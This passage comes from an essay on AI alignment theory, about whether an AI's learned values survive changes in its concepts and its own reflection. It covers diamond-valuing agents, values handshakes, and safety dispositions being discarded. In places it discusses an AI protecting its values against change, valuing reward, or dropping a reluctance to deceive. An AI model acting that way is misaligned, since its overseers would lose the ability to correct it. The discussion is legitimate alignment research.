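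| Updates accepted | Stones produced | Worth of each stone by the original concept | Total worth by the original concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |

After ten updates, the AI is producing more stones than ever, but all of them are worthless by its original concept. Smaller steps make the change even harder to notice. If the prototype moves ten units in steps of size s, the AI takes 10/s steps and counts a loss of (s/10)² at each one, for a total of only s/10. The apparent loss is 10% with steps of one unit and 1% with steps of a tenth of a unit, although the prototype ends up in the same place.

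This result depends on the formula. The value is almost flat near the prototype, so a small change lowers it very little. If the value fell linearly with distance, the losses from many small steps would seem to add up to the loss from one large step. Still, it isn't strange for a concept to treat near-perfect examples as about equally good, and most people wouldn't care about a slight difference between two good diamonds.

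The AI could defend itself by keeping a copy of its original concept and checking every update against it, much as Armstrong advises an AI to check for splintering. In this example, the check would reveal a problem at the second update, when the total worth, measured by the original concept, falls slightly below 1. An AI that could foresee the whole series at the start would also refuse to begin, but it would have to predict the effects of things it hasn't learned yet.

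However, keeping the original concept would make it harder for the AI to correct real mistakes, such as an early belief that a certain imitation was a diamond. If the AI's other concepts have changed as well, it may need to translate the old one before it can use it. It also has to save a copy early, when it is less able to see why it might need one. Later, it will not be able to tell from its current concept that anything has gone wrong.

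### Prototypes instead of definitions

A designer who tried to write down a goal about diamonds would have to decide how pure a diamond must be and which arrangements of atoms count. Some people come to care about diamonds without ever defining them, and Turner thinks his AI can also do without a definition. Its diamond-shard responds most strongly to clear examples, so the AI steers towards those. If the same shard still guides the AI when it is more intelligent, the AI should steer towards futures that contain typical diamonds.

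Turner claims only that the AI would make a great many diamonds while also having other values. In December 2022 he added a note saying he wasn't trying to create a diamond maximiser, which he thought would be extremely hard and unnatural. Soares objected that this was a different problem from the one MIRI had posed, which was how to build an AI that would definitely optimise for one simple thing. MIRI wanted a solution because it would teach people how to aim a mind at a target. But a value can survive an ontology shift without being the only thing an agent cares about, so Turner's claim is enough here.

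An AI that responds to a signal for diamonds might search for whatever activates the signal most, even if that isn't a diamond. Turner compares this with wanting to spend time with friends. He could search for the plan his future self would rate most highly as time with friends, but he doesn't want to, because he expects he would end up daydreaming instead of seeing them. One commenter wondered how this differed from thinking very hard about what to do. Someone who considered every possible plan would eventually find the ones best at misleading them. Turner was confident that there was a difference and argued that intelligent people generally want to avoid misleading themselves this way.

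Some difficult cases help to show how much a prototype can settle.

Laboratory-grown diamonds have the same crystal structure as mined ones. The AI in Turner's story ends up synthesising diamonds in large quantities, so Turner evidently expects it to accept them as diamonds. It probably would if its prototype was based on appearance and structure. But the AI learned its concept partly from people, and some people think a real diamond must come from the ground. If that became part of the prototype, the AI would value laboratory-grown stones less and might prefer to mine.

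Simulated diamonds are a harder case because they are part of the training. The AI learns by imitation in simulations, and Turner also imagines it earning rewards for collecting diamonds in video games. One commenter worried that an AI trained mostly in simulation might care about simulated diamonds and not real ones. The prototype argument suggests that the AI would prefer a physical diamond if its most typical examples were physical. But that preference doesn't determine how the AI would use its resources. Suppose it values a simulated diamond at a thousandth of a real one, but can make it with a millionth of the resources. The same resources would then produce a thousand times as much value in simulation, so the AI might use them to simulate diamonds instead of making real ones.

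This would be more tempting the more the AI cares about quantity, and Turner's training encourages it to care. At one stage, the trainers have it choose between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, and the trainers reward the AI for taking it and penalise it for choosing the certain two. Turner acknowledges that this makes the AI more like a maximiser, at least in similar situations. The more it resembles one, the less it can rely on typical examples, because borderline cases that are easy to produce start to matter.

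Finally, suppose someone replaces the carbon atoms in a diamond with silicon, one at a time. Silicon can form the same type of crystal, so the result is a piece of silicon. Halfway through, the stone might be silicon carbide, which jewellers sell as a substitute for diamond. Turner's AI doesn't need to decide at which atom the diamond ceases to exist. Its interest can fade gradually, and as long as it can get ordinary diamonds, it has little reason to care about the in-between stones. But if the in-between stones are much cheaper, it needs to know how many of them are worth one diamond, and its training may not have given it a clear answer.

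### Positive values and prohibitions

If values last because agents keep using them, some kinds of value should last longer than others. In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* (2022), Turner argues that an AI is more likely to keep a desire to protect people than a rule against killing them. A desire for something can extend itself by leading the agent into situations that strengthen it, as the baby's juice-shard did at every stage of its growth from a reflex into planning.

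A rule against killing seems to have no such way to grow. It may become a little stronger when it stops the AI from killing someone, but it doesn't lead the AI into more situations where it applies. Turner therefore expects it to remain primitive and to have little influence on what kind of agent the AI becomes. The AI's other values might even lead it to work around the rule. A plan to remove the rule would be hard to adopt if the AI could see that the plan would lead to killing, but if the killing were less obvious, the rule might never activate.

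One commenter thought the real difference was how much the agent's choices affect the outcome. A baby near some juice can get it or not, depending on what she does, so reward can strengthen the choices that work. Most agents can easily avoid killing anyone, so the outcome is the same whatever they choose, and they learn little from it. But the same can be true of juice. Someone who always carries a juice dispenser will have juice whatever they do, and someone lost in a desert won't have any, so neither would develop much of a desire for it.

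This suggests that a prohibition could become sophisticated where it was easy to kill people by accident. Turner agreed that it might, but still felt that prohibitions differed from desires in a way he couldn't quite put into words. A desire for juice steers the agent towards more juice, whereas a rule against killing doesn't steer it towards situations where the rule matters.

Turner also suggested that people usually define themselves by positive values rather than prohibitions. Psychological research gives this only limited support. *Proscriptive versus prescriptive morality* (2009) reports seven studies comparing what people think they should do with what they think they shouldn't. Both were well represented and carried equal moral weight, but people treated the prohibitions as stricter and more like duties. The studies didn't measure which kind of value lasts longer. Laws and other people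 also reinforce a person's prohibitions, but they might not reinforce an AI's.

Turner's argument about how values grow also applies to ontology shifts. An AI that protects people every day constantly uses its concept of a person, and rewards keep tying the value to the version of the concept it currently plans with. A prohibition that rarely activates may stay tied to old features. The AI police officer who thought death meant a stopped heart had a rule like this, and surgeons suffered as a result. But frequent use also gives rewards more chances to alter a value, including in ways nobody intended. If trainers often mistake flattery for help, an AI's desire to help people could change considerably while its rarely used rule against killing barely changed.

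## When a new concept redefines what was valued

The girl who stopped minding when cars were scrapped and started minding when trees were felled could describe her change in two ways. She might say that she had always cared about living things and had been wrong about which things were alive. Or she might say that she used to care about things that move and act, and now cares about something else. If the first description is right, her new concept corrected her mistake about what her value covered, and if the second is right, it replaced the value. An agent that protects its values, like the AI in Turner's story, would want to accept corrections and resist replacements, so it needs a way to tell them apart.

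### Concepts that a better theory might discard

In 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that few human values would fit easily into a much better ontology. His first example was people who dislike betting. According to a family of theorems in decision theory, an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility will make payments that predictably lose it money. But Ngo saw no principled line between losing money and spending it, so someone who turns down a favourable bet may be irrational, or may be paying for the satisfaction of not betting. If this person learns more about uncertainty and realises that every action is a kind of bet, it is hard for them to go on thinking that betting is bad, because there is no alternative to it.

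Ngo suspected that even happiness might not make much sense to someone who fully understood minds. He was also pessimistic about human values more generally. He argued that they grew out of learned rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolved as proxies for passing on genes. People can decide to value something for its own sake even if it began as a rule of thumb. But he thought the concepts in such rules tend to be limited and messy, and that people find it hard to keep caring about them after understanding them deeply. Shards also start as rules of thumb, so the argument applies to them too.

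Some readers thought Ngo was giving up the old concepts too readily. One pointed out that investing in a startup is a bet in the ordinary sense, with high risk and high reward, but getting out of bed isn't. Another said that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, has a place in useful models of human beings. If future decision-makers decided that happiness wasn't real, they would have chosen models that leave it out.

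These replies are persuasive when the old concept still applies to something. For example, an agent can keep the narrow concept of a bet alongside the broad one. But the replies don't help an agent whose old concept turns out to apply to nothing.

### The lost god and the missing cake

Thane Ruthenis, another AI safety researcher, replied that ontology shifts do no harm to real values. A woman who values her faith in God and then stops believing may really have valued something that went with faith, such as a sense of spiritual purpose, which she can now pursue directly. Or her faith may have served another value, such as having an accurate picture of the world, which she thought included God. Or she may have valued God himself, in which case she still does, and the world has turned out to be worse by her standards than she thought.

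Ruthenis compares her to a boy who comes home from school looking forward to a cake his mother promised to bake, but finds she was too busy. The boy is disappointed, but he values cake as much as before and may even bake one himself.

One reader objected that the two losses are different, because the missing cake doesn't affect whether anything else is good, whereas many believers think that other things are good because of God. Ruthenis answered that someone who values things only because God commands it values them instrumentally. That is right if the believer obeys out of, say, gratitude, which can still guide him after he loses his faith. But he may value obeying God for its own sake, in which case he would keep a value that nothing he does could satisfy.

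Another reader imagined a robot that cares only about pleasure and learns that nothing in its universe can have experiences. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to this robot and didn't see that as a problem for the theory. In a sense the robot's value has survived, but it now gives every outcome a score of zero, so it can't help the robot choose. If the robot had other values, they would determine its decisions, and it would behave as if it no longer valued pleasure.

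Ruthenis also suggested reversing the claim and defining "values" as whatever survives an ontology shift. This is open to the objection that the claim becomes empty, because one of Ruthenis's descriptions will fit whatever the former believer does next. If she takes up meditation, she valued spiritual purpose. If she loses all interest in religion, her faith was a means to something else. If she mourns for God, she still values him. The boy's case is more informative because we knew what he wanted before he got home. If he had lost his taste for cake on the way, we could have said that his values had changed.

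It is hard to think of behaviour that Ruthenis would accept as a counterexample. One reader asked what Ruthenis would do after discovering that all of Ruthenis's actions had served an unconscious goal of killing everyone, and that only jumping out of a window would prevent this. Ruthenis answered that jumping would be a mistake caused by learned bad habits of thought. On this view, a goal could still be a person's real value even if the person died to defeat it.

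However, Ruthenis also made a testable claim that people's underlying values are the main predictor of what they pursue after they lose their faith. To test it, we could ask two believers with the same creed what they get out of their religion. Suppose one mainly loves the company and the other mainly wants moral guidance. If both later lose their faith, Ruthenis should expect the first to look for another community and the second for another source of guidance. If what they do depends mostly on whom they happen to meet next, the claim is wrong. A later section describes research on people who leave a religion.

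*What's a good ontology?* (2015) takes the opposite view, that changing your ontology generally means changing your values. It adds that an agent can judge a new concept only by the ontology and values it already has. This view can also become empty, because if we identify a value by the exact concepts it uses, any change to those concepts produces a new value. We can't tell from either definition whether the girl's concern for trees was a correction. That depends on how far her old value already settled the cases her new concept raised.

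### Fitness, friends and a gear

Ngo and Ruthenis returned to the subject in 2023, in the discussion under Ngo's *Value systematization*. This time they argued about whether a value changes when an agent fits the thing it values into a more abstract picture of the world.

Ruthenis thought it usually doesn't. An agent may describe the world at several levels, such as people, social groups and countries, and translate its values from one level to the next. If u(x) is the value of a detailed situation x, the value of a large-scale state s is

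u′(s) = E[u(x) | s]

which is the average value of the detailed situations that s makes likely. Suppose an agent cares only that its friends Alice and Bob have jobs, and counts one point for each. If each has a 90% chance of a job in a boom and a 70% chance in a recession, a boom is worth 1.8 and a recession 1.4. The agent will try to improve the economy, but only for the sake of its friends. If they were insolvency lawyers and the percentages were the other way round, it would hope for a recession.

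Ngo replied that the lower level often changes. Before Darwin, people had noticed that organisms seemed well fitted to their surroundings, but their concept of fitness was vague and mixed up with theology. The theory of evolution changed the concept. In Ngo's view, biologists realised that the old concept was underspecified and didn't really make sense, rather than just drifting into using a different one.

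Ruthenis answered that Ngo was conflating two processes, an ontology shift and the translation of values within an unchanged world model. Ruthenis claimed that people who learn to think about whole societies don't start to care about their friends differently. Ngo thought they often do, and asked how many students with strong political beliefs would say their beliefs had no effect on how they felt about friends who disagreed. Ruthenis conceded the point and chose a simpler example, an agent that wants a certain gear to turn once a minute. Ruthenis argued that learning what the gear does in the machine would give the agent no reason to want anything else.

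Ngo listed three ways in which even this value could change. As the gear wears down, the agent may have to think about what makes it the same gear over time. If the agent learns about relativity, it will discover that "once a minute" depends on who is measuring. A gear that turns once a minute by its own clock takes 75 seconds to turn once as measured by someone passing at 60% of the speed of light. Finally, the agent may realise that it had been thinking of the gear as the one that drives the piston, when a different gear drives the piston.

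Ruthenis attributed all three to the agent correcting its model of the gear. Changes in what counts as a gear or as spinning are ontology shifts, which the example was meant to exclude. The piston case is an ordinary mistake. If you are about to send money to a friend and find that you have the wrong account number, you use the right one, and this correction doesn't involve your values.

Ngo then described a version in which the agent makes no mistake. It knows which gear drives the piston and wants that particular gear to turn. Later, it doesn't mind if someone swaps the gear for a copy, as long as the gear driving the piston turns. Its values might change this way because the gear repairs itself and its atoms are constantly being replaced, so there is no clear line between this gear and another, while "the gear that drives the piston" is easy to define.

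According to Ruthenis, this agent couldn't inspect its value directly and had guessed that it cared about one particular gear. When it first considered a swap, it learned that its guess was probably wrong.

Ruthenis claimed that an agent won't want to change a value if its model is accurate at the level where the value applies and no other value conflicts with it. Ngo said he totally agreed, but he thought this condition rarely holds, because every agent has an incomplete ontology and most human values concern things far more complicated than gears. They still disagreed about what the agent finds when its concepts prove inadequate. Ruthenis thinks there is a hidden value to discover, whereas Ngo thinks the old value may not have covered the case.

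### Two people who refuse to coerce

Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives the example of two people who think it is wrong to coerce others and make large sacrifices to avoid it. Both then come to see themselves as made up of many parts that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. Sometimes one part puts great pressure on the rest, for example by making the person feel guilty. They now have to decide whether that is coercion, and it is hard to believe that the question has a hidden answer.

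One decides that only coercing other people is wrong, and continues to force himself to do his duty. The other decides that coercion within a person is wrong too, and lets her moral side coerce the rest of her less. They started with almost the same value and adopted the same new ontology, but will now live differently. Ngo doubts that there is a uniquely reasonable answer.

Ngo also describes a shift in ontology that brings people's values closer together. An egoist cares only about his own pleasure, and a utilitarian cares about everyone's. Both come to believe, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued, that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. The utilitarian has little to change, but the egoist no longer has a single future self to look after, and if he is reasonable he will care somewhat about people who are only partly him. Ngo thinks that the more values converge this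 way as ontologies improve, the closer we are to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

Ngo acknowledges that this depends on what counts as a reasonable way to restate a value. An agent could always pretend to believe its old ontology and act on its old values, and if that counted as reasonable, hardly any values would have to converge. But our concept of reasonableness belongs to an ontology too, so Ngo asks whether different ideas of what is reasonable would converge as our concepts improve. He is more optimistic about that than about moral values, though he doubts that a complete account of rationality exists.

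### Water, gold and phlogiston

Philosophers of language have studied a similar question about words. On an older theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it, so "water" would mean something like the clear liquid in lakes and rivers. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that this theory is wrong for names of natural substances.

*Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) describes an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that its lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water without a chemical test. In 1750, an English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about what each called "water". Putnam held that the Earth speaker's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If the Earth speaker had visited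 Twin Earth and called the liquid there water, he would have been wrong, although chemists could not have shown this until about fifty years later.

This is possible because speakers use samples as well as descriptions to fix what a word refers to. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that water is the same liquid as most of what people around him call water. Scientists can later discover what makes two samples the same liquid. Kripke called a term "rigid" if it refers to the same thing in every possible world. If "water" is rigid, in a world where the lakes had always contained XYZ, they would not have contained water.

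If values work like this, a new concept can reveal what they were about all along. Putnam's own example is gold. Most people who wear a gold wedding ring care that it really is gold, but few of them could tell, so they rely on experts. If a jeweller tells a woman that her ring is brass, she will probably be upset, which shows that she valued the gold and not the way it looked.

But Putnam's theory is about what words refer to, and a person can value something the word doesn't refer to. Someone from Earth who wanted to swim in a lake would probably be just as happy in a lake of XYZ. Learning that it isn't water would correct what he calls it without changing what he wants. The woman with the ring is different because she was already prepared to let an expert tell her whether she had what she wanted. A shard that responds only to a yellow shine has no such disposition to defer. If an AI with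 that shard learned chemistry and began to seek only real gold, it would be hard to call the change a correction.

The theory also requires the right groupings to exist in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests and actions. Chemical elements are the standard examples. Coercion is a much less promising candidate, since we can't discover whether it includes guilt by analyzing a sample.

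Even with substances, pointing can be ambiguous. A glass of water is a sample of water, of liquid, and of things people drink, so someone has to settle which kind of sameness matters. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam can't fully solve this problem because he held that natural kinds depend on people's interests. If so, he loses the single notion of sameness that was supposed to keep the reference of scientific terms fixed when theories change.

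Sometimes an old concept turns out to refer to nothing. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Later chemists explained burning by oxygen, which burning things take up. They decided that phlogiston did not exist, because nobody had ever had a sample of it and oxygen did almost the reverse of what phlogiston was supposed to do.

A value that mentioned phlogiston could still have a clear successor. Chemists also thought that air full of phlogiston could not support breathing. A doctor who wanted to keep phlogiston out of a sickroom so that his patients could breathe could have switched to making sure the air contained enough oxygen. This fits Ruthenis's account well. But someone who cared about phlogiston for its own sake could not have learned from chemistry what to care about instead.

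### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a default for such cases in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. He imagines a species that values warmth in the world for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When they picture particles bumping into each other, the species' members feel none of the pleasure they get from thinking of something warm. They could conclude that heat does not exist, and despair.

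Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that heat is this motion, and that warm water contains as much of it as ever. Their emotions respond automatically to the picture of the world they were born with, not to physics, so he advises them to imagine warmth whenever they think of the moving particles. In general, if X turns out to consist of Y, they should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. One test is to ask what they would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested that it was upsetting.

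Unlike Ruthenis, Yudkowsky presents this as advice, not as a description of what happens to values. In his example, an agent that is confused about heat could either stop valuing warmth altogether or come to value the motion of particles. Either result would be consistent, and an agent that had reached one would not want to move to the other, so the confused agent can't use consistency to choose between them. Yudkowsky appeals instead to an intuition he hopes the agent still has, that ending up valuing nothing would not be sensible.

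It is unclear how to apply the default when an old concept covered two things. If the species had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, it would have to decide whether to value both kinds of heat or reconsider one of them.

Some theories about what makes a thing good should be dropped when the world model changes. Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had concluded that caloric was what made warmth good should start again from his feelings about warmth, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky says much the same about a believer who thought that goodness was whatever God wanted, and who then lost her faith. She could despair or look for the nearest thing to a god, but he finds it more appealing for her to return to the feelings she had before she adopted the theory.

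An agent that goes back like this could lose a great deal. Yudkowsky notes that some of humanity's best moral ideas may have come from theories with factual mistakes. For example, Christian beliefs about the soul seem to have contributed to the movement against slavery. He leaves open which theories an agent should keep.

It also requires an earlier feeling to go back to. A person who stops believing in caloric still enjoys warmth. The baby with the juice pouch would still like sugar if she changed her mind about what juice was. An AI whose value formed around a mistaken concept may have no such feeling, especially once training has ended and it no longer receives rewards. One commenter in another discussion worried that an AI that valued warmth might drop the value when it learned about particles.

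### Whether there was an answer beforehand

If there was already a fact about which successor the old concept meant, the new concept reveals what was valued; otherwise, it replaces it. There was such a fact for the woman with the ring, because of what gold is and because she was willing to defer to experts. Field thought there was none for Newton's "mass", and there seems to be none for Ngo's two opponents of coercion.

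A narrow range of experience makes this more likely. Suppose every case of coercion the two had considered had three features: someone applied pressure, someone acted against their own wishes, and these were different people. Suppose every case they considered harmless had none of these features. The features can combine in eight ways, and the two have opinions only about the combinations with all three or none. Each of the other six could count as coercion or not, so there are 2⁶, or 64, ways to extend their concept. A clear verdict about someone who bullied himself into working would rule out half of these, while even a thousand more ordinary threats would rule out none.

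Most of the 64 would be unnatural, and the two might reject those at once. But they couldn't choose between "pressure on another person" and "pressure on anyone" by simplicity alone.

An AI's training can leave the same kind of gap. Ngo considers an AI that comes to value getting a high reward. This goal is simple during training, but there is no obvious way to apply it once training stops. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, suggested that the AI might care about the reward it would get if the current episode were included in its training data. Ngo answered that this concept is unclear in many cases, such as when the AI's own actions affect whether the episode is included, or when developers are training several versions of the AI on different data. Training would not have required the AI to distinguish between these possibilities, so there may be no fact about which it valued.

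More varied training could help values survive a change in world model. One commenter argued that learning systems always use many overlapping ontologies in different situations, so their values come to carry over between ontologies long before any major discovery. Another pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course on quantum mechanics. A third replied that losing belief in an all-powerful creator can change people's goals. Both observations could be right, since people have a lifetime of practice at thinking about the same friends and paintings in different ways, but may have thought about God in only one way.

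Developers may be able to check whether an AI had an answer beforehand, because they can copy the AI. Suppose they make two copies of the agent that wanted its gear to turn. They ask one copy whether it would mind if someone replaced the worn gear with an identical new one. They ask the other whether it would want the original back if someone had secretly swapped it for a lookalike. Then they ask each copy both questions and let it think for as long as it likes. If the copies end up with different values, the order of the questions helped determine the result, and it would be misleading to say that either copy had discovered what it valued all along.

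If the copies agree, there may have been a fact about what they originally valued, but the new ontology might also have pushed both towards the same answer. As Ngo noted, "the gear that drives the piston" can be much easier to define than "this particular gear". The developers could check for this by including an agent whose training had clearly taught it to value one particular gear, whatever that gear did. If that agent also came to value whichever gear drove the piston, the copies' agreement would be poor evidence about their original value.

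## How reflection decides which values are carried over

The copies of the gear agent are reflecting when they consider whether an identical new gear would do. Reflecting on learned values is difficult because a shard is only a tendency to act in a certain way when the agent represents its situation in a certain way. To plan, an agent has to compare outcomes, including outcomes in situations it has never met. For example, a woman who flinches at spiders can't tell from the flinch how many spiders she should accept in exchange for a cheaper house.

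### Turning shards into goals

We can write a shard as a function s(c, a), which gives the push towards action a in context c. A goal is a function g(w), which gives the value of an outcome w. De Blanc's φ only turns one g into another, so it can't produce a g from an s.

Ruthenis, who argued that real values survive ontology shifts, begins an account of how people manage this with the fact that they can change their behaviour very quickly, which is a puzzle for shard theory. Someone who has given to local charities since childhood may stop soon after discovering utilitarianism, although any shard about utilitarianism would be new and presumably weak. A prisoner of an ideological state can pretend to have whatever values the guards want to see, without having a shard for each.

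Ruthenis infers that people also have a planner, which might be separate from the shards or might consist of shards that specialise in planning. Its goal is to satisfy the person's shards, weighted by their strength. But some shards apply only in particular contexts, and others are reflexes with no goal. The planner therefore has to "compile" them first, much as a compiler turns code into a form that a machine can run.

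In one of Ruthenis's examples, a man resting at night in an unfamiliar forest hears crunching sounds and is on his guard before he knows why. Later he reflects on this, remembers that an animal attacked soon afterwards, and turns the reaction into an explicit rule to beware of sounds like that at night. He can now use the rule in advance, by not camping beside a noisy waterfall, and teach it to his child. Next he asks what the rule is for, and arrives at the goal of not being ambushed. This goal gives him reason to watch for odd smells and moving grass, which never triggered the original reaction. From this and similar goals, such as escaping from fights he can't win, he might arrive at a general goal of avoiding death.

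Ruthenis expects a sufficiently advanced mind to keep reflecting until all its goals fit into one. Turner agreed that how shards generalise is a real question, but doubted that the process ends in a single goal.

Every step involves some interpretation, and a shard can have more than one valid reading. The first two examples below are Ruthenis's, and the third adapts one from the same discussions.

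| What the person does | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Panics at the sight of a spider | She dislikes spiders and should avoid them | She has an unwanted reflex and should get rid of it |
| Follows the moral habits of her upbringing | The rules matter in themselves | The rules are a rough guide to making people happy |
| Works hard whenever she is at school | She should work as hard as possible | She should work at least a certain amount |

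If the woman who panics at spiders is offered a good job in a place with large ones, she should turn it down under the first reading, but accept it and find a therapist under the second. Both readings fit everything the shard has made her do, so her past behavior doesn't settle whether the reaction is a value at all. This resembles splintering, except that her concept of a spider is clear and hasn't changed.

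Ruthenis thinks people cope so well with ontology shifts because a new ontology requires this kind of interpretation, which they already do all the time. They regularly apply old preferences to cases those preferences don't cover, as when someone who likes winning learns chess and starts trying to checkmate the opponent's king.

It is less clear what makes an agent act on the compiled goal. Ruthenis imagines someone who hates spiders and bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. He never pictures the night in detail, so his spider-shard stays inactive until he wakes with a spider on his nose. If he had known that he wanted to avoid spiders, he could have checked the plan for them. One commenter replied that checking isn't enough, because without some aversion to spiders he would notice that the plan involved them and carry on. On this view, planning consists of shards responding to imagined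 situations, without a separate planner. Each response shapes the next thought, much as each word a language model adds becomes part of the text it continues.

Ruthenis was unsure how a system for pursuing compiled goals would arise. The disagreement matters for ontology shifts. If the commenter is right, a compiled goal works only while the agent's thoughts still trigger the old shard, so a change of concepts that disables the shard also disables the goal. If Ruthenis is right, the goal can outlive the shard it came from.

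### Widening a concern or discounting it

Soares doubted that training would tie an AI's goals to diamonds. He also argued that even if it did, reflection could ruin the result, because what becomes of an AI's shards is very sensitive to how it resolves its internal conflicts.

In his example, people care about others enough that they probably couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand people one after another, yet they can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency in himself might decide that he should care about people even when they aren't in front of him, or that he should care about the people in front of him no more than he would if the situation were abstract.

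To see how much these conclusions differ, suppose each death he would witness has a weight of 1 in his decisions and each distant death a weight of 0.00001.

| How he resolves the conflict | Weight of one killing face to face | Weight of a bomb that kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't | 1 | 1 |
| He widens his concern | 1 | 100,000 |
| He discounts his concern | 0.00001 | 1 |

Either change makes him consistent, because both lead him to treat the bomb as 100,000 times as bad as a single killing. But if sparing the city required a sacrifice with a weight of 10, he would make the sacrifice after widening his concern and refuse after discounting that concern. Consistency gives him no reason to prefer one change to the other.

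The strength of a feeling may not determine whether it survives reflection either. Soares describes someone who really enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but we can't conclude that it will be the one that remains after reflection. Turner thought strength was some evidence, because people are more likely to endorse what they often enjoy, though he accepted that there are obvious exceptions.

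In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, Soares and Yudkowsky write that an agent settles its inner conflicts using whatever drives govern it while it reflects. Because of the other things they care about, some people torn between spite and reconciliation lean towards reconciliation as they grow wiser. An AI might have a conflict between two alien drives, and would settle it using other drives that are just as alien.

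*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* argues that reflection corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. An AI that makes bad predictions has a reason to improve them, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But if an AI wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will see that having this goal leads to such cheesecakes, so by its own standards it has no reason to change the goal.

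As evidence that small differences can have large effects, Soares and Yudkowsky mention people they know who trace their personal philosophy to a single thought they had one day when they were about six. These people tend to say that the thought wasn't inevitable. This is weak evidence, because people can't remember what would have happened otherwise, and a child inclined to have such a thought might have reached the same philosophy by another route. But the argument doesn't depend on these cases. It requires only that an agent could resolve some conflicts in more than one way, as the man with the bomb could.

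He could also leave the conflict alone. Ngo points out in *Value systematization* that people feel a strong urge to systematise their moral views but hardly ever systematise their tastes in food. He thinks AIs may systematise their values much less than people do. If so, reflection would change fewer of their values than Soares fears. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI in the first row of the table would still be willing to bomb cities.

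### The values handshake

Turner first replied to Soares by arguing that an AI protects its own values, since a diamond-shard weighs against any change that would lead to fewer diamonds. A strong shard that is active during reflection can, in effect, prevent its own removal.

His second reply was that shards can often all do better by agreeing on a joint policy. Suppose the AI in his story is near a diamond when it gets a brief chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere. The nearby diamond activates its desire to see diamonds, so it goes to look, and the chance passes. If it had acquired the hundred first, it could have come back to look at the one, which would have satisfied both its desire to acquire diamonds and its desire to see them.

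Each shard gives an AI that can see this a reason to replace its competing impulses with a single policy. Turner calls this a "values handshake". He expects it to end in a utility function that applies in every situation, so the AI's values would stop being context-bound. Each value would then apply whether or not its old activation context was present, with a weight already set by the shards that were active during the handshake.

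Turner distinguishes conflicts over resources from conflicts between incompatible goals. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples compete for energy and materials, but the agent can divide these between them, perhaps by using one type of comet for diamonds and another for staples. Cruelty towards a rival group and kindness towards everyone can't both be satisfied, and Turner expects the agent to remove whichever shard the more reflective ones oppose. He thinks an agent keeps a shard only if it is active during reflection and across many situations. So the enjoyment of mockery might well disappear, but for an understandable reason.

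This answer works well for the mockery example but less well for the bomb. The man's concern for others would weigh against discounting distant deaths if it were active while he reflected. But people in front of him activate that concern, and nobody is in front of him when he thinks about a distant city. He is trying to decide whether the concern also activates for people he can't see.

The handshake also doesn't settle how to divide the gains. If two shards each get 30 units of a resource while they are in conflict, and the conflict wastes another 40, both gain from any agreement that gives each of them more than 30. One of them might therefore end up with 31 units or with 69. A slight advantage during the bargaining could then decide most of what the AI does afterwards, which is close to what Soares was worried about.

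Turner expects an AI's shards to make it reject any utility function with foreseeably bizarre results, such as filling the universe with tiny objects that only technically count as dogs and diamonds. One reader agreed, but asked whether the AI might still choose a bad utility function by mistake, since individual shards needn't be very intelligent. The shards protect the AI only against results it can foresee. The reader also worried that competition might force AIs to adopt a single goal before they were ready.

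Another reader thought shard theory didn't explain how simple rules, such as going to any diamond in view, become shards that negotiate like rational agents. Turner agreed that this was a substantial gap.

### Which shards take part in reflection

A commenter on Turner's exchange with Soares accepted that reflection would tend to preserve values, but argued that the final utility function would mostly extend the one or few shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, rather than give every shard a share. On this view, an interest in science or a desire for power would have an advantage because it would already belong to the part of the agent that first begins to reflect.

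The commenter feels an urge to eat ice cream whenever some is in view, but doesn't think eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good and doesn't expect any amount of reflection to change that. The urge is more like a piece of arbitrary code attached to the mind. It takes no part in reflection, and the commenter has to plan around it using the values that do, as Turner could with his craving for pretzels.

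Under the earlier rule for the robot on the server farm, a shard's influence is its strength multiplied by its activation, so a weak shard could outweigh a strong one during reflection. Suppose the urge for ice cream has a strength of 5 and curiosity has a strength of 1. In front of an ice cream stall, both have an activation of 0.9, so the urge has an influence of 4.5 and curiosity has 0.9. During reflection, curiosity's activation stays at 0.9 but the urge's falls to 0.05, which reduces the urge's influence to 0.25. If the agent fixed its values at that moment, curiosity would get more than three times as much weight as the urge.

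The commenter expects many of an AI's safety properties to resemble the urge. For example, training might produce a strong reluctance to deceive that activates whenever the AI talks to someone but has no connection to the reasoning it uses to revise its values.

However, an agent may still discard a value that has shaped its reasoning for years when it reflects on what to keep. Soares and Yudkowsky describe an AI that has an impulse of curiosity but isn't fond of it. Once this AI can calculate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, it may conclude that it has outgrown the impulse and remove it. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* notes that people came to value curiosity for its own sake, but that this wasn't inevitable.

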